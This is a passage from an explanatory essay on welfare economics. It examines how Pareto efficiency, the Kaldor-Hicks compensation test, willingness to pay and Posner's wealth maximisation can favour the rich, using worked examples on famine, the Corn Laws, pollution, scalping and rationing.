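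The charge is much stronger against someone who uses the standard as a rule for action, holding that the government should change nothing unless the change is a Pareto improvement. If the landowner starts with 9.5 units, the rule forbids taking any of his grain to feed the labourer. If a land reform had already left the landowner with 9 units and the labourer with 1, the same rule would forbid taking the labourer's grain away. The rule protects whatever people already have. In the first case both men have a veto, but the landowner's protects 9.5 units of grain and the labourer's only half a unit, so the rule does more for the rich.

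The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns (2013), in *Economics as a moral science*, makes the related point that the criterion takes no account of whether the starting point was fair. A reader, Bruce Wilder, complains under her post that the criterion puts "the endowments of the propertied and powerful off-limits". His complaint is true of the rule for action, but not of the criterion when economists use it only to sort outcomes into efficient and inefficient ones, since the 9 and 1 split passes just as easily.

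People can easily slip from the criterion to the rule. Suppose a minister asks an economist whether to tax the landowner, and she answers that, as an economist, she can recommend only changes that harm nobody. She may think she has stayed out of the argument, but if the minister takes her answer as advice not to act, the labourer dies. She could defend that advice by saying that the landowner has a right to his grain, but that is a moral claim about property. It doesn't follow from Pareto's definition, so she would have to argue for it.

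Robeyns also objects to Pareto improvements themselves. The economist Gregory Mankiw had written about changes that help some people and harm nobody, asking "who could possibly object?" Robeyns answers that anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself could object if the very rich get richer while people in misery stay exactly as miserable. This view is reasonable, but it is a different complaint from the one about weights, because a utilitarian who counted everyone's welfare equally would also approve if the landowner's harvest doubled and the labourer got nothing more.

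If people care about inequality, a change that widens it may leave some of them worse off in their own judgment, and then it isn't a Pareto improvement. Markey-Towler (2017), in *Economics Cannot Isolate Itself from Political Theory*, argues that once people have preferences about society as a whole, every realistic state of affairs is Pareto optimal, because any change would displease somebody. He concludes that the criterion gives no guidance and that all policy advice includes a political judgment. "Every" seems too strong, since few people mind when a neighbour mends a leaking roof. But his argument does apply to a famine in which feeding one person means taking food from another. If nearly every state of affairs is Pareto optimal, a rule that permits only Pareto improvements permits almost no change.

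### Transfers that nobody makes

The second welfare theorem may seem to solve this problem. Coles and Hammond prove a version of it that holds even when some people cannot survive without trade. In the example, transferring half an acre from each landowner to each labourer is enough for the market to reach the outcome with 9 units and 1, in which everyone lives. On this view, one can leave production and trade to the market and the distribution of wealth to the government.

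In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), Sen objected that the theorem helps little unless somebody will make the transfers. A government would need to know a great deal about people to work out the right transfers, and people who expect to lose have no reason to reveal that information. Even a government that knew enough might lack the power or the will to take land from its owners. If the transfers will not happen, an economist who recommends the market has to judge it by the outcome people will get without them.

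The labourers can't bring the transfer about themselves. If they all withdrew from the market and traded only with each other, they would still have half a unit of grain each. Charity might save them, but Coles and Hammond doubt that it would be enough, because each donor can leave the giving to others. (A landowner who cared enough about a labourer would count the gift as a gain, and feeding him would then be a Pareto improvement.)

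Although Bengal was no textbook market, it is evidence of how a government may behave when people need a transfer. The Famine Code of 1883 obliged the authorities to organise relief once they had declared a famine, but they never declared one. Sen quotes the governor's explanation to the viceroy: "we simply have not the food to give the prescribed ration". London could have sent more food. Ó Gráda reports that in the summer of 1943 the British war cabinet offered at most 50,000 tons of Australian wheat and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley, and in September it decided against diverting ships to carry grain to India before the next harvest.

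Many economists would reply that they never meant Pareto efficiency to be a complete test of a society. Another reader of Robeyns's post describes it as "a very low bar", which economists chose in order to avoid debates about distribution. On this defence, the test is informative when an outcome fails it, because somebody could then gain at no one else's expense. Coles and Hammond do not really disagree. They call the criterion ethically inadequate unless economists add judgments about the distribution of income, or at least about relieving extreme poverty. The defence is a good one for economists who make those judgments or openly leave them to others.

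Pareto efficiency is a low bar, but judging outcomes by it can still mislead when one outcome passes and another fails. Suppose the government feeds the labourer through a clumsy rationing scheme that lets one unit of grain in ten rot, leaving the landowner with 7.5 units and the labourer with 1.5. This is inefficient, like the division that left loaves to go mouldy, but going back to the market would not be a Pareto improvement, because the labourer would die. An economist who prefers the market outcome because only that outcome is efficient is making a judgment that Pareto's standard does not support, and one that favours the landowner.

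## The repeal of the Corn Laws and the compensation test

In 1846 the British parliament repealed the Corn Laws, a set of tariffs on imported grain. Repeal made food cheaper but reduced landlords' rents, so it was not a Pareto improvement. In 1938 the economist Roy Harrod asked what entitled economists to say that the country as a whole had gained. In Waldmann's summary, Harrod argued that the community's gain exceeds the landlords' loss only if one treats everybody affected as equal in some sense. Robbins had excluded that assumption from science.

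Harrod wanted to keep it. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, quotes his warning that under Robbins's rules the economist as adviser would be "completely stultified". Robbins replied that same year that he had started out as a utilitarian and had himself found the implications hard to accept. He still held that economics as a science could prescribe nothing.

Kaldor answered in 1939 that economists could judge repeal without comparing different people's satisfaction. Suppose that repeal is worth £12 million to the people who buy bread and costs the landlords £9 million. The buyers could pay the landlords £9 million and still be £3 million better off, so repeal passes the compensation test. In a passage quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, an entry in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, Kaldor wrote that it was "quite sufficient" for the economist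 to show this. He thought that whether the landlords should actually be paid was a political question, on which economists had no special authority.

Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, took up the test a few months later. He compared people's satisfactions to readings from thermometers that work on different principles. Combining the readings requires giving each a weight, and equal weights are "just one possible system of weights like the rest". He also complained that Marshall and Pigou added up gains in money without allowing for the difference in what money is worth to rich and poor, as their own principles required. So one of the test's inventors had already made something like the critics' charge against his predecessors. He thought the test escaped the charge because it does not add up people's satisfactions.

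Hicks worried more about the losers than economists' current use of his name suggests. Past reforms, he wrote, had left behind "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name". He did not think the losers should always get compensation, since some might not deserve it and others should have foreseen the risk. But he wanted economists to consider each reform together with a plan for compensation, count the production that would be lost through the plan, and withhold their approval until they had done so. Few analysts follow this advice. Zerbe and Scott observe in *(Almost) Everybody Wins* that compensation almost never follows when a project passes the test, and that the cost of finding the losers and measuring their losses would often use up the whole gain.

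If the bread buyers do pay the landlords, everyone is better off and nobody has to compare the two groups' satisfactions. If they don't, the test shows only that they could have paid. Ian Little objected in 1950 that anyone who recommends a policy because the winners could pay assumes that a merely possible improvement is worth having, which is a value judgment. Scarantino reports that Robbins came to agree. In 1959 Robbins described the large literature on compensation as mostly wasted effort.

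### Landlords and bread buyers

The losers in Kaldor's example were landlords, so the test does not always favor the rich. It compares sums of money, and many poor people can together have more money at stake than a few rich ones.

Whether repeal passed the test is less certain. *The Economic Consequences of Sir Robert Peel* (Irwin and Chepeliev 2020) models the effect of removing a 28 percent tariff on grain from the British economy of 1841. In the model, landowners lost 4 to 5 percent of their income, while the incomes of workers and owners of capital rose by about 1 percent. The welfare of the richest tenth fell by about 1.4 percent, and that of everyone else rose by 0.3 to 0.6 percent. But Britain traded so much that its purchases raised the world price of wheat and its additional exports lowered the price of textiles. These losses cancelled out the gains from freer trade, and the first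 version of the paper found a net loss for Britain of 0.1 to 0.3 percent. Kaldor's own example may therefore narrowly fail his test if only people in Britain count. Foreign wheat farmers and buyers of British cloth gained, and the total would probably be positive if they counted too.

The same estimates show how a sum of money can differ from a sum of welfare. In the model, the richest tenth does 35 percent of the country's spending. Its loss of 1.4 percent is therefore about 0.5 percent of national spending, while everyone else's gain is only 0.2 to 0.4 percent. If ε is 1, a one percent change in what people can buy matters equally to everybody. Repeal then raises total welfare, because out of every hundred people, ten lose 1.4 units of welfare each, or 14 in all, and ninety gain 0.3 to 0.6 each, or 27 to 54 in all.

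On these figures, an analyst who adds up gains and losses in pounds would side with the landlords, and one who counts everyone's welfare equally would side with the bread buyers. But the monetary total is too close to zero to support a firm conclusion. When Irwin and Chepeliev also ran the model on assumptions closer to those for a small country, whose trade does not affect world prices, the total was plus 0.6 percent.

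### A polluted lake

Wealth affects the test more visibly when people could lose something they couldn't afford to buy. Suppose a factory would gain $100,000 by discharging waste into a lake. A poor village on the shore would accept no less than $300,000 to give up its clean water, but could pay at most $40,000 to get it. The test then leaves the right with whoever already holds it. If the village has a right to clean water, pollution fails the test because the factory's gain wouldn't cover the $300,000 the village would require. If the factory has a right to pollute, a clean-up also fails because the village can't pay the $100,000 the factory would lose.

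The villagers can consistently name two such different sums. Suppose they have about $46,000 a year between them, ε is 1, and clean water does them as much good as having seven and a half times as much money. To make up for dirty water, they would need about $346,000 a year, $300,000 more than they have. To get clean water, they would pay all but about $6,000 of their money. The next table adds two villages with the same preferences but different amounts of money.

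| Money the village has | Least it would accept | Most it would pay | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11,500 | $75,000 | $10,000 | Dirty lake, whoever holds the right |
| $46,000 | $300,000 | $40,000 | Whoever holds the right keeps it |
| $460,000 | $3,000,000 | $400,000 | Clean lake, whoever holds the right |

Clean water adds the same amount to utility in all three villages. The richest village gets it and the poorest loses it, regardless of who has the legal right. The poorest villagers would sell their right for, say, $80,000, but the test does not require the factory to pay them, so they may end up with a dirty lake and no money.

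In the middle row, the result also depends on how the analyst measures the loss. If she asks how much the villagers would accept to put up with the pollution, it costs $300,000 and fails the test. If she asks how much they would pay to prevent it, the cost is $40,000 and the pollution appears to produce a surplus of $60,000. Zerbe and Scott note that the two measures often differ widely, so a project may pass on one and fail on the other.

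Lozada (2021) applies the test to theft. Suppose the owner of a violin would sell it for $5,000. If a collector who would pay $8,000 steals it, the theft passes the test, because he could compensate the owner and still gain. If a student who can pay only $2,000 steals it, the theft fails, however much she loves the violin. Lozada sets aside the effect on other people's incentives, which is a large part of why economists oppose theft. But the same asymmetry applies when a government takes land for a road, which does not encourage theft. The government passes the test when it takes from people who would accept little and gives to people who could pay a lot.

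### Scitovsky's reversal

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that a change and its reversal can both pass the compensation test. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman later gave a simple example, which *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) adapts to wheat and cotton. A farmer has two sacks of wheat, and a weaver has one bale of cotton. A project would switch an acre of land from wheat to cotton, leaving the farmer with one sack and the weaver with two bales. Each would rather have one unit of each good than two units of either.

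The project passes the compensation test because, once it is in place, the weaver could give the farmer a bale. He would then have a sack and a bale, which he prefers to his original two sacks, and she would have one bale, as she did before.

Undoing the project also passes the compensation test, so by that test each situation is better than the other. If the project were undone, the farmer would have two sacks again and could give one to the weaver. She would then have a sack and a bale, which she prefers to two bales, and he would have one sack, as he did under the project.

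The trouble arises because the test compares one particular division of the old goods with every possible division of the new ones. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. Paul Samuelson showed in 1950 that this was not enough, because the stricter test can approve a project if its output is divided one way but not if it is divided another way. The verdict then depends on distribution, which economists had hoped to keep out of it. Samuelson's own standard, which few policies can meet, was that for every division possible without the project, there must be one possible with it that is better for everybody.

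Just and colleagues reply that reversals are rare in practice. Neither situation in the example makes good use of the land. Before the project, growing cotton on the second acre would have given the farmer one unit of each good and left the weaver no worse off. A reversal cannot happen if one of the two situations has no such waste, or if the winners actually compensate the losers. If technology stays the same, Just and colleagues argue, a reversal also requires a good that somebody buys less of as they get richer. New technology usually lets a country produce more of some things without producing less of others, which also rules out a reversal.

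The reply works well for a bridge or a better plough, but less well for a change in the law. Zerbe and Scott, one of whom also wrote the reply, concede that a legal change can easily allow more of one good to be produced but less of another, as when a rule against pollution reduces a factory's output but helps other industries. Reversals are then possible again. Repealing the Corn Laws was a change in the law, as are many measures that governments now submit to cost-benefit analysis.

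### The Boadway paradox

Cost-benefit analysts usually add up what each winner would pay for a change, subtract what each loser would need in compensation, and check whether the result is positive. They don't usually work out whether a new division of goods could make everybody better off. In 1974 Robin Boadway found that the result can be positive even when a change only moves goods from one person to another.

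Ruth and Paul can illustrate this if their tastes differ. Suppose again that there are 100 loaves and 100 litres of oil, but that Ruth now spends a quarter of her money on bread and the rest on oil, while Paul does the opposite. At first they are equally rich. A loaf and a litre of oil each cost $1, Ruth has 25 loaves and 75 litres, and Paul has 75 loaves and 25 litres. Then somebody transfers wealth from Paul to Ruth until she has three-quarters of their combined wealth. Demand for bread falls, because Ruth cares less about it than Paul does, and the price of a loaf drops to 60 cents while a litre of oil still costs $1. Ruth now has 50 loaves and 90 litres, and Paul has 50 loaves and 10 litres.

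Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, and the amounts of bread and oil are the same, so Ruth can't compensate Paul and still gain. Yet when their gains and losses are added up in money, the transfer seems to produce a surplus of $4. At the new prices, Ruth has goods worth $120 and could be as well off as before with $88, so she would pay up to $32 for the transfer. Paul has goods worth $40 and would need $68 to be as well off as before, so he would need $28 in compensation.

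The $4 surplus could not be realized because there is not enough bread. If Ruth and Paul each had just enough money to be as well off as before, they would want a total of 122 loaves and 83 litres at the new prices. These would cost about $156, which is $4 less than the $160 the available goods are worth. But there are only 100 loaves, so when Paul spent his compensation, the price of bread would rise and the surplus would disappear.

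Reversing the transfer also produces a surplus, because at the old prices Paul would pay $41 to go back and Ruth would need $36 to agree. An analyst who relied on the sum would approve the transfer from Paul to Ruth and then approve reversing it, so the paradox doesn't favour the rich.

In a 1990 review article, Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson argued that this is the normal case. A compensating variation is the amount a winner would pay for a change, or the amount a loser would need as compensation, counted as a negative, at the prices that hold after the change. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law summarises their result as showing that when an economy moves from one efficient outcome to another, the sum of these amounts is never negative, and is positive whenever relative prices change and people substitute one good for another in response. The sum is thus even less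 reliable than the compensation test, because it gives contradictory results whenever the test does and can also give them when the test doesn't, as it does for Ruth and Paul.

The sum is consistent under special conditions: if relative prices stay the same, if people never substitute one good for another, or if everybody has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions at every level of income, as Ruth and Paul did in the original example. Blackorby and Donaldson concluded that a notion of efficiency independent of the distribution of income "makes no sense in real-world economies".

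Analysts can reply that a new park or a local road hardly changes any prices. This is a good reply because the false surplus shrinks much faster than the change that produces it. If the transfer had raised Ruth's share of wealth from 50 percent to 52.5 percent instead of 75 percent, the surplus would have been about 5 cents. The objection is more serious for policies meant to change prices across a whole country, such as a tariff on its main food. Even such policies can have a small effect on prices. In the first version of Irwin and Chepeliev's paper, repeal reduced the price of grain by only about 4 percent, counting home-grown and imported grain together.

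### Winning some and losing some

Hicks offered another defence in 1941. He argued that if a country made every change that passed the test, almost everyone would probably be better off in the long run, because people who lost from one change would gain from others. Zerbe and Scott, who trace the idea to Edgeworth in 1888, think it justifies cost-benefit analysis better than the compensation test does. They would still adopt every project whose benefits exceed its costs, but would judge that rule by its results over many projects.

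A lottery shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose each project gives $3 to half the population and takes $1 from the other half, with the winners drawn at random each time. After 20 projects the average person is $20 ahead, and only about six people in a thousand have lost money overall. If instead the same half wins every time, that half ends up $60 ahead and the other half $20 behind. The projects, the dollar totals and the number of winners from each project are the same in both cases.

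Zerbe and Scott ran a more elaborate simulation with up to 100 projects. Taxpayers shared the costs roughly as they share American income tax, and the computer chose the beneficiaries at random. After about 20 projects, about 90 percent of the population had gained overall. The figure rose no further because the top tenth of taxpayers bore about 70 percent of the costs. When everyone paid the same amount, most runs left nobody worse off.

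These results depend on drawing winners and losers afresh for each project, and Zerbe and Scott say that real projects don't meet this condition. Political favours and interest groups' influence on government agencies can help the same people repeatedly. When gaining from one project improved a person's chances of gaining from the next, fewer people gained overall. When each project changed the odds by less than 10 percent, at least nine people in ten still gained overall in 91 percent of runs. When the change could be anything up to 30 percent, that happened in only 60 percent of runs.

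The simulation also assumes that everyone who benefits from a project gets the same number of dollars. This leaves out the critics' complaint that an analyst who measures benefits by willingness to pay will find larger ones where people are richer. Zerbe and Scott acknowledge that, for this reason, more projects that favour the rich may pass. In Nyborg's example, the power line and the waste dump both went to the poorer area, and a third project would probably go there too. Even if everybody did come out ahead, that would only mean they were better off than with no projects at all. A rule that gave each rich person $1,000 and each poor person $1 would meet that standard, even though another rule might do far more for the poor.

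Losses can also build on each other. Zerbe and Scott warn that poorer people who bear large costs can pay less to avoid the next project, which may start a downward spiral. Suppose the middle village loses its lake because an analyst counts only the $40,000 it could pay, and that losing its fishing cuts its money from $46,000 to $11,500. If another factory then wants to pollute the village's well, and the villagers value the well as they valued the lake, the factory will pass the test even if the law gives them a right to clean water.

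## Selling a scarce medicine or a ticket to the highest bidder

Richard Posner, an American judge who did much to bring economics into legal scholarship, imagined two families who both want growth hormone, which is scarce and very expensive. The poor family has a child who will be a dwarf without it. The rich family has a child who will reach normal height anyway but could gain a few more inches, and the rich parents buy the hormone. Posner wrote that it is "more valuable to the rich than to the poor family", because his textbook measures value by willingness to pay.

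In the same passage, which Whitney quotes in the course notes *Economics 357*, Posner argues that the poor family could not borrow enough to buy the hormone against what the child would earn as an adult of normal height, because the earnings left after living expenses would be worth less today than the hormone costs. Suppose the child would earn $1.5 million in today's money and spend $1.4 million of it on living expenses. No sensible lender would advance more than $100,000, so if the hormone cost $150,000, the family would go without it.

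Posner then says that the hormone would bring more happiness to the poor family, and that efficiency therefore "has limitations as an ethical criterion of social decisionmaking". Posner, a leading user of the word, thus openly admits what critics accuse economists of hiding. On his definition, one can call the sale to the rich family efficient and also think it the wrong outcome without contradiction. So "efficient" as Posner uses it does not mean that the rich count for more, but he still needs to explain why anyone should pursue efficiency in this sense.

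### Wealth as a goal for judges

Posner's theory is that judges generally do, and should, decide hard cases to maximise society's wealth. In *Is Wealth a Value?* (1980), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explains what this means before attacking it. Each thing is worth what its holder is willing and able to pay for it, and a society's wealth is the total. Someone who pays $4 for something she would have paid $5 for adds a dollar to that wealth.

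Suppose a confectioner's noisy machine disturbs the doctor next door. Stopping it would cost the confectioner $10, and the noise costs the doctor $9. Pareto's standard doesn't help a judge choose, because either ruling hurts one of them and both outcomes are efficient. Posner's rule lets the machine run. If bargaining cost nothing, the machine would run whatever the judge decided, because a doctor with a right to quiet would sell it for between $9 and $10. If bargaining costs more than $1, they won't make that deal, so under Posner's rule the judge gives the right directly to the confectioner, who would have bought it. The confectioner then keeps the whole $10 and the doctor gets nothing. Farber (2003) notes in *What (If Anything) Can Economics Say About Equity?* that Posner's rule is the compensation test with every gain and loss converted into money.

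Dworkin asked why more wealth in this sense should make a society better. A person with more wealth can buy more, but this reason doesn't carry over to a society, because a society isn't a person. In Dworkin's example, Derek would sell a book for $2 and Amartya would pay $3 for it. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, at less expense than haggling would have involved, so wealth rises by nearly a dollar. Dworkin asked whether this increase is a gain at all, rather than whether it outweighs the injustice to Derek, and thought most people would agree that it isn't a gain.

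The tyrant example still bears on Posner's theory, even if Posner would tell the two men to trade. Posner recommends trade because it proves that the buyer values the thing more, and here the tyrant already knows that. Where trade is too costly, judges should, under his theory, impose the result that a market would have produced, as the tyrant does.

A utilitarian should disagree with Dworkin about this version of the story. If a dollar matters equally to both men, Amartya gets more from the book than Derek did, so total welfare has risen slightly. But this argument values welfare and uses dollars only to measure it. Dworkin challenges that measure in his second version. Derek is poor and sick, the book is one of his few comforts, and he would sell it for $2 only because he needs medicine. Amartya is rich and would pay $3 on the off chance of reading it one day. The transfer still adds a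 dollar of wealth, but welfare falls sharply.

Dworkin accepted that wealth might still be useful. It might cause other improvements, give a society the means to relieve poverty, or serve as a target for institutions that would do badly if they aimed at happiness directly. The story of the book doesn't refute these claims, but anyone who makes them has to show that the extra wealth has those effects.

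Posner replied in the same volume of the *Journal of Legal Studies* with *The Value of Wealth* (1980). The year before, he had written that economic analysis had some claim to be an attractive basis for ethical judgments, and that he was less sure about utilitarianism. He later argued that nearly everyone would consent in advance to common-law rules that maximise wealth, because nobody knows which side of a lawsuit they will be on. Farber thinks this argument works only if the rules have little effect on people's preferences or on the distribution of wealth. It works well for drivers, who may be either the injurer or the victim, but a family that already knows it is poor has no such reason to agree that scarce medicines should go to the highest bidder.

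Posner's other main defence is that courts can't effectively promote goals other than efficiency. In *The Economic Approach to Law* (2003), a chapter of his textbook, he argues that efficiency may therefore dominate judge-made law even if it is a minor part of ethics. According to Whitney's notes, courts can't redistribute wealth effectively partly because litigants on either side are a mix of rich and poor, and partly because people adapt to the rules. If property law favours farmers over ranchers to help the poor, some rich ranchers will take up farming.

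By this time Posner was claiming much less for wealth. He told readers of the textbook that "there is more to justice than economics", and in an essay that Farber quotes he wrote that cost-benefit analysis "ratifies and perfects an essentially arbitrary distribution of wealth". His defence of the courts is reasonable for an institution as imprecise as a court, but it doesn't apply to a health service with ten doses of hormone and fifty applicants, which can give the doses to the children who would otherwise have dwarfism.

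### Tickets and the two meanings of "value"

In his textbook *Principles of Microeconomics*, Gregory Mankiw presents ticket scalping as an example of how markets reach efficient outcomes. In his example, a theatre sells seats too cheaply, the first people in the queue get them, and scalpers resell them to the people who will pay most. Economists commonly say these buyers "value" the tickets most, which many readers will take to mean that the buyers are the keenest to go.

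Suppose that Paul has an income of $20,000 and would pay at most $50 to see a musical, while Ruth has an income of $400,000 and would pay at most $1,000. If utility is logarithmic in income, people who would give up the same share of their income for something would benefit equally from it. Paul and Ruth would each give up at most a quarter of one percent, so the show would do them equal good. If Ruth were only mildly interested and would pay at most $60, she could still outbid Paul, although the show would do her about a seventeenth as much good as it would do him.

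As in the earlier market, the comparison depends on ε. Ruth's $1,000 represents a twentieth of Paul's gain if ε is 2, and about four and a half times his gain if ε is 0.5.

Prices are still some guide to what people want. Someone who has just eaten won't buy a sandwich, while a hungry person with a hundredth of her income will. Most people have no interest in most goods, and among people with similar incomes, a higher bid usually means a keener buyer. Higher ticket prices may also fund more performances. But none of this justifies inferring from Ruth's higher bid that she would get more enjoyment.

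Defenders of resale can reply that they never made that inference. An economist who says that Ruth values the ticket more means that it is worth more money to Ruth, just as a surveyor who values a house estimates its price and not the owner's happiness. Any such valuation needs a unit, but the choice often doesn't change who values the ticket more, because all units that people can easily trade rank the bidders in the same order. Measured in sacks of rice, Ruth's bid is still twenty times Paul's, since she can buy the rice. Measured in hours of standing in the rain, Paul's bid might well be higher, unless Ruth can pay somebody to stand there for her.

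A better reply is that a planner who cares about welfare might have reason to use money as the unit. The planner would multiply each bid by the bidder's distributional weight. If cash has already been redistributed until an extra dollar is equally worth giving to anyone, these weights are all equal, and the ticket should go to the highest bidder. If Ruth and Paul have the same utility function and count equally, the planner reaches this point by equalizing their incomes at $210,000, after which both would bid $525. Equal incomes aren't always enough, because a person with a costly disability may need an extra dollar more than someone else on the same income.

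Even a planner who has not reached that point may do better by redistributing cash than by holding down the price of a ticket. If Paul wins a free ticket in a draw and sells it to Ruth for $500, he gains about ten times what the show was worth to him, and Ruth is better off too. Banning the sale would hurt them both. But if a scalper's software buys the ticket before Paul reaches the front of the queue, Ruth still sees the show, the scalper gets her $500, and Paul gets nothing.

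The reply is therefore sound advice for someone who will actually transfer the money. As a defence of the usual claim about resale, it has the same weakness as the compensation test, because people who praise scalpers for their efficiency don't expect them to pay Paul. Mankiw does tell readers, just before the example, that policymakers often care about equity as well as efficiency. But a reader who remembers only that tickets go to those who value them most will probably have learned something false about welfare.

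### How much a bid reveals

Nobody can observe utility directly, so an analyst may have to use bids as a rough guide to it. In *Willingness to Pay*, Bar-Gill measures how far bids can mislead. Bar-Gill considers a choice between two projects funded by general taxes, one that would help a richer person and one that would help a poorer person, and asks how many times more good the poorer person's project could do and still attract the lower bid.

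With logarithmic utility and a small benefit, the amount a person will pay for a given gain in welfare is roughly proportional to their wealth. An American at the 60th percentile of wealth had about $170,000 in 2016 and one at the 40th had about $50,000, so the poorer person's project could do about 3.4 times as much good as the richer person's and still lose. Between the 70th percentile, at about $280,000, and the 30th, at about $19,000, the ratio is over 14.

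The error grows with the size of the benefit, because nobody can bid more than they have. For the largest benefits that Bar-Gill considers, the two figures rise to about 17 and 200. A man with $19,000 who would give up all of it for a treatment loses to a woman who would give $20,000 out of her $280,000. Bids are therefore least reliable when a poor person has the most at stake, as with growth hormone for a child who would otherwise be a dwarf.

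An analyst who knows people's wealth can correct the bids by asking what someone of middling wealth would pay for the same benefit. For the pair at the 60th and 40th percentiles, Bar-Gill multiplies the poorer person's bid by 2.2 to 2.6, depending on the size of the benefit. For the other pair, the multiplier is about 8 to 25. The same correction changes Paul's $50 and Ruth's $1,000 to $525 each.

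The correction would be a mistake if the people who benefit also have to pay. Suppose a regulator considers requiring a safety feature that would add $300 to the price of a cheap car, but buyers of such cars would pay only $100 for it because they need the money for rent and food. A regulator who replaced their bids with the national average could make them pay for something that does them less good than the money would. In Bar-Gill's example with the wider gap in wealth, a poorer person might have to pay up to nine times what the benefit is worth to him.

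The critics' complaint leads to the wrong policy when the question is what people should have to buy for themselves, because a low bid correctly shows that a poor person has better uses for the money. Sunstein (2007), in *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare*, notes that one can also defend willingness to pay as a way to respect people's own decisions. Both arguments are about such purchases, and neither is a reason to let bids decide who gets a fixed number of doses.

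### When rationing does better than a price

If bids reflect both wants and wealth, a planner who can't see either has to guess which matters more in a given market. Martin Weitzman worked out a rule for this in 1977. He compared selling a fixed supply at a single price with giving everybody an equal ration that they can't resell, and asked which comes closer to distributing the good by need alone.

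Suppose four households need fuel and there are 40 cans. Two live in draughty houses and should ideally get 12 cans each, while the other two should get 8 each. One household of each kind is rich and buys three more cans than it would on an average income, and the other is poor and buys three fewer.

| Household | By need alone | At a single price | Equal rations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughty house, rich | 12 | 15 | 10 |
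| Draughty house, poor | 12 | 9 | 10 |
| Snug house, rich | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| Snug house, poor | 8 | 5 | 10 |

Selling at a price leaves each household three cans away from its ideal amount, and rationing leaves it two cans away. If each extra can is worth steadily less than the one before, the welfare lost grows with the square of the error, so selling loses 9 units of welfare for every 4 lost by rationing. If need varied more and income mattered less, so that the ideal amounts were 14 and 6 cans and income shifted purchases by only one can, selling would lose 1 unit for every 16 lost by rationing. Selling does better than rationing when people's needs differ a lot and their ability to pay differs little.

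This rule suggests selling sandwiches and perhaps rationing fuel in a cold winter. Growth hormone requires neither method, since a doctor can tell which children are likely to have dwarfism. Nobody can tell how enthusiastic a fan is in the same way, so the case for allocating by price is stronger for theatre seats than for medicine.

Weitzman's comparison covers only who gets the good, not who gets the money. In 2021 Piotr Dworczak, Scott Duke Kominers and Mohammad Akbarpour studied a planner who controls both but can't see anyone's income. People differ in how much they want the good and how much they need money. The planner can infer only the ratio between the two from a bid, but low bidders tend to need money more.

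Suppose Ruth and Paul are equally keen on the musical, and two other people, one as rich as Ruth and the other as poor as Paul, are each a twentieth as keen. Ruth bids $1,000 and Paul bids $50. The other rich person also bids $50, and the other poor person bids $2.50. The planner knows that the highest bidder is rich and the lowest is poor, but can't tell which of the two people bidding $50 is Paul.

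Suppose there are two tickets, and a dollar is worth 1 unit of welfare to a rich person and 20 to a poor one. The show is then worth 1,000 units to each keen person and 50 to each lukewarm one, so giving the tickets away by lottery produces 1,050 units on average. Selling them for $50 each gives Ruth a net gain of 950 units. The other buyer gains nothing, because he pays exactly what the ticket is worth to him. The sale also raises $100, and sharing it equally among the four adds 1,050 units, for a total of 2,000. If the $100 goes instead to a scalper as rich as Ruth, it adds only 100 units, and the total is 1,050, the same as the lottery's.

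Dworczak and his colleagues found that sharing out the proceeds usually helps poor potential buyers more than capping the price does, because the people who need money most often aren't buying. The main exception is a good that almost everyone wants, such as housing. In that case, it can help to let buyers choose between paying full price for a guaranteed purchase and paying a lower price for a chance at one, because those who choose the lower price are mostly short of money.

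The case for controlling prices is stronger when poor people are the sellers. Someone willing to sell something for very little probably needs cash badly. The planner may do best to pay more than the market price and, if too many people want to sell, choose among them by lottery. The lottery will pick some sellers who value the item more than others who were turned away, but more money reaches those who need it.

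### Requiring a cheap basic option

A regulator often can't set every price or hand out the proceeds, because a private firm does the selling. Mäkimattila (2026), in *Inequality-Aware Regulation*, studies a monopolist that offers several qualities at different prices. The regulator puts higher distributional weights on customers who would pay less, and can require the firm to offer certain options but can't stop it from adding others. The best policy in this model is to require cheap basic options and let the firm design and price its premium ones. If the regulator puts enough weight on the customers who would pay least, requiring a single basic option is enough.

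Suppose a theatre has equal numbers of rich and poor customers. A good seat costs the theatre $60 to provide and is worth $200 to a rich customer. Without regulation, the theatre sells good seats for $200 and turns the poor away. A regulator considers two basic options. An ordinary seat costs $20 to provide and is worth $100 to a rich customer and $40 to a poor one. A seat behind a pillar costs $10 to provide and is worth $50 to a rich customer and $30 to a poor one. The table shows what happens when the regulator sets the price of each so that the theatre earns the same profit.

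| | No regulation | Ordinary seat for $35 | Pillar seat for $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a good seat | $200 | $135 | $155 |
| Gain to each poor customer | $0 | $5 | $25 |
| Gain to each rich customer | $0 | $65 | $45 |
| Profit per pair of customers | $140 | $90 | $90 |

Rich customers gain too, because the theatre has to cut the price of a good seat to stop them from switching to the basic one. The worse seat does more for the poor because few rich people would switch to a seat behind a pillar, so the theatre can charge more for its good seats and sell the pillar seats at a loss. Mäkimattila proves that, in general, the more a regulator favours low bidders, the lower the optimal quality of the basic option, but its price falls enough to leave the lowest bidders at least as well off.

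Governments already have rules like this. New York's Affordable Broadband Act requires internet providers to offer an affordable basic service but lets them price faster ones more freely, and German private health insurers must offer standard cover at a capped premium. The theatre example leaves out the risk that a regulator who doesn't know a firm's costs will demand too much, causing a high-cost firm to shut down and leave poor customers with nothing.

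If every dollar counts equally, whether it goes to a customer or to the firm, the best policy in Mäkimattila's model maximises total surplus. The case for the cheap seat depends on weighting dollars unequally, which assumes that people who bid little are mostly poor. If high bids reflect need instead, as they might for a painkiller among patients with similar incomes, the policy can reverse. When the firm's costs are known and the regulator strongly favours high bidders, Mäkimattila finds that it may be best to require a single premium option at a price below cost and let the firm design the cheaper ones.

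## The money value of a life in rich and poor countries

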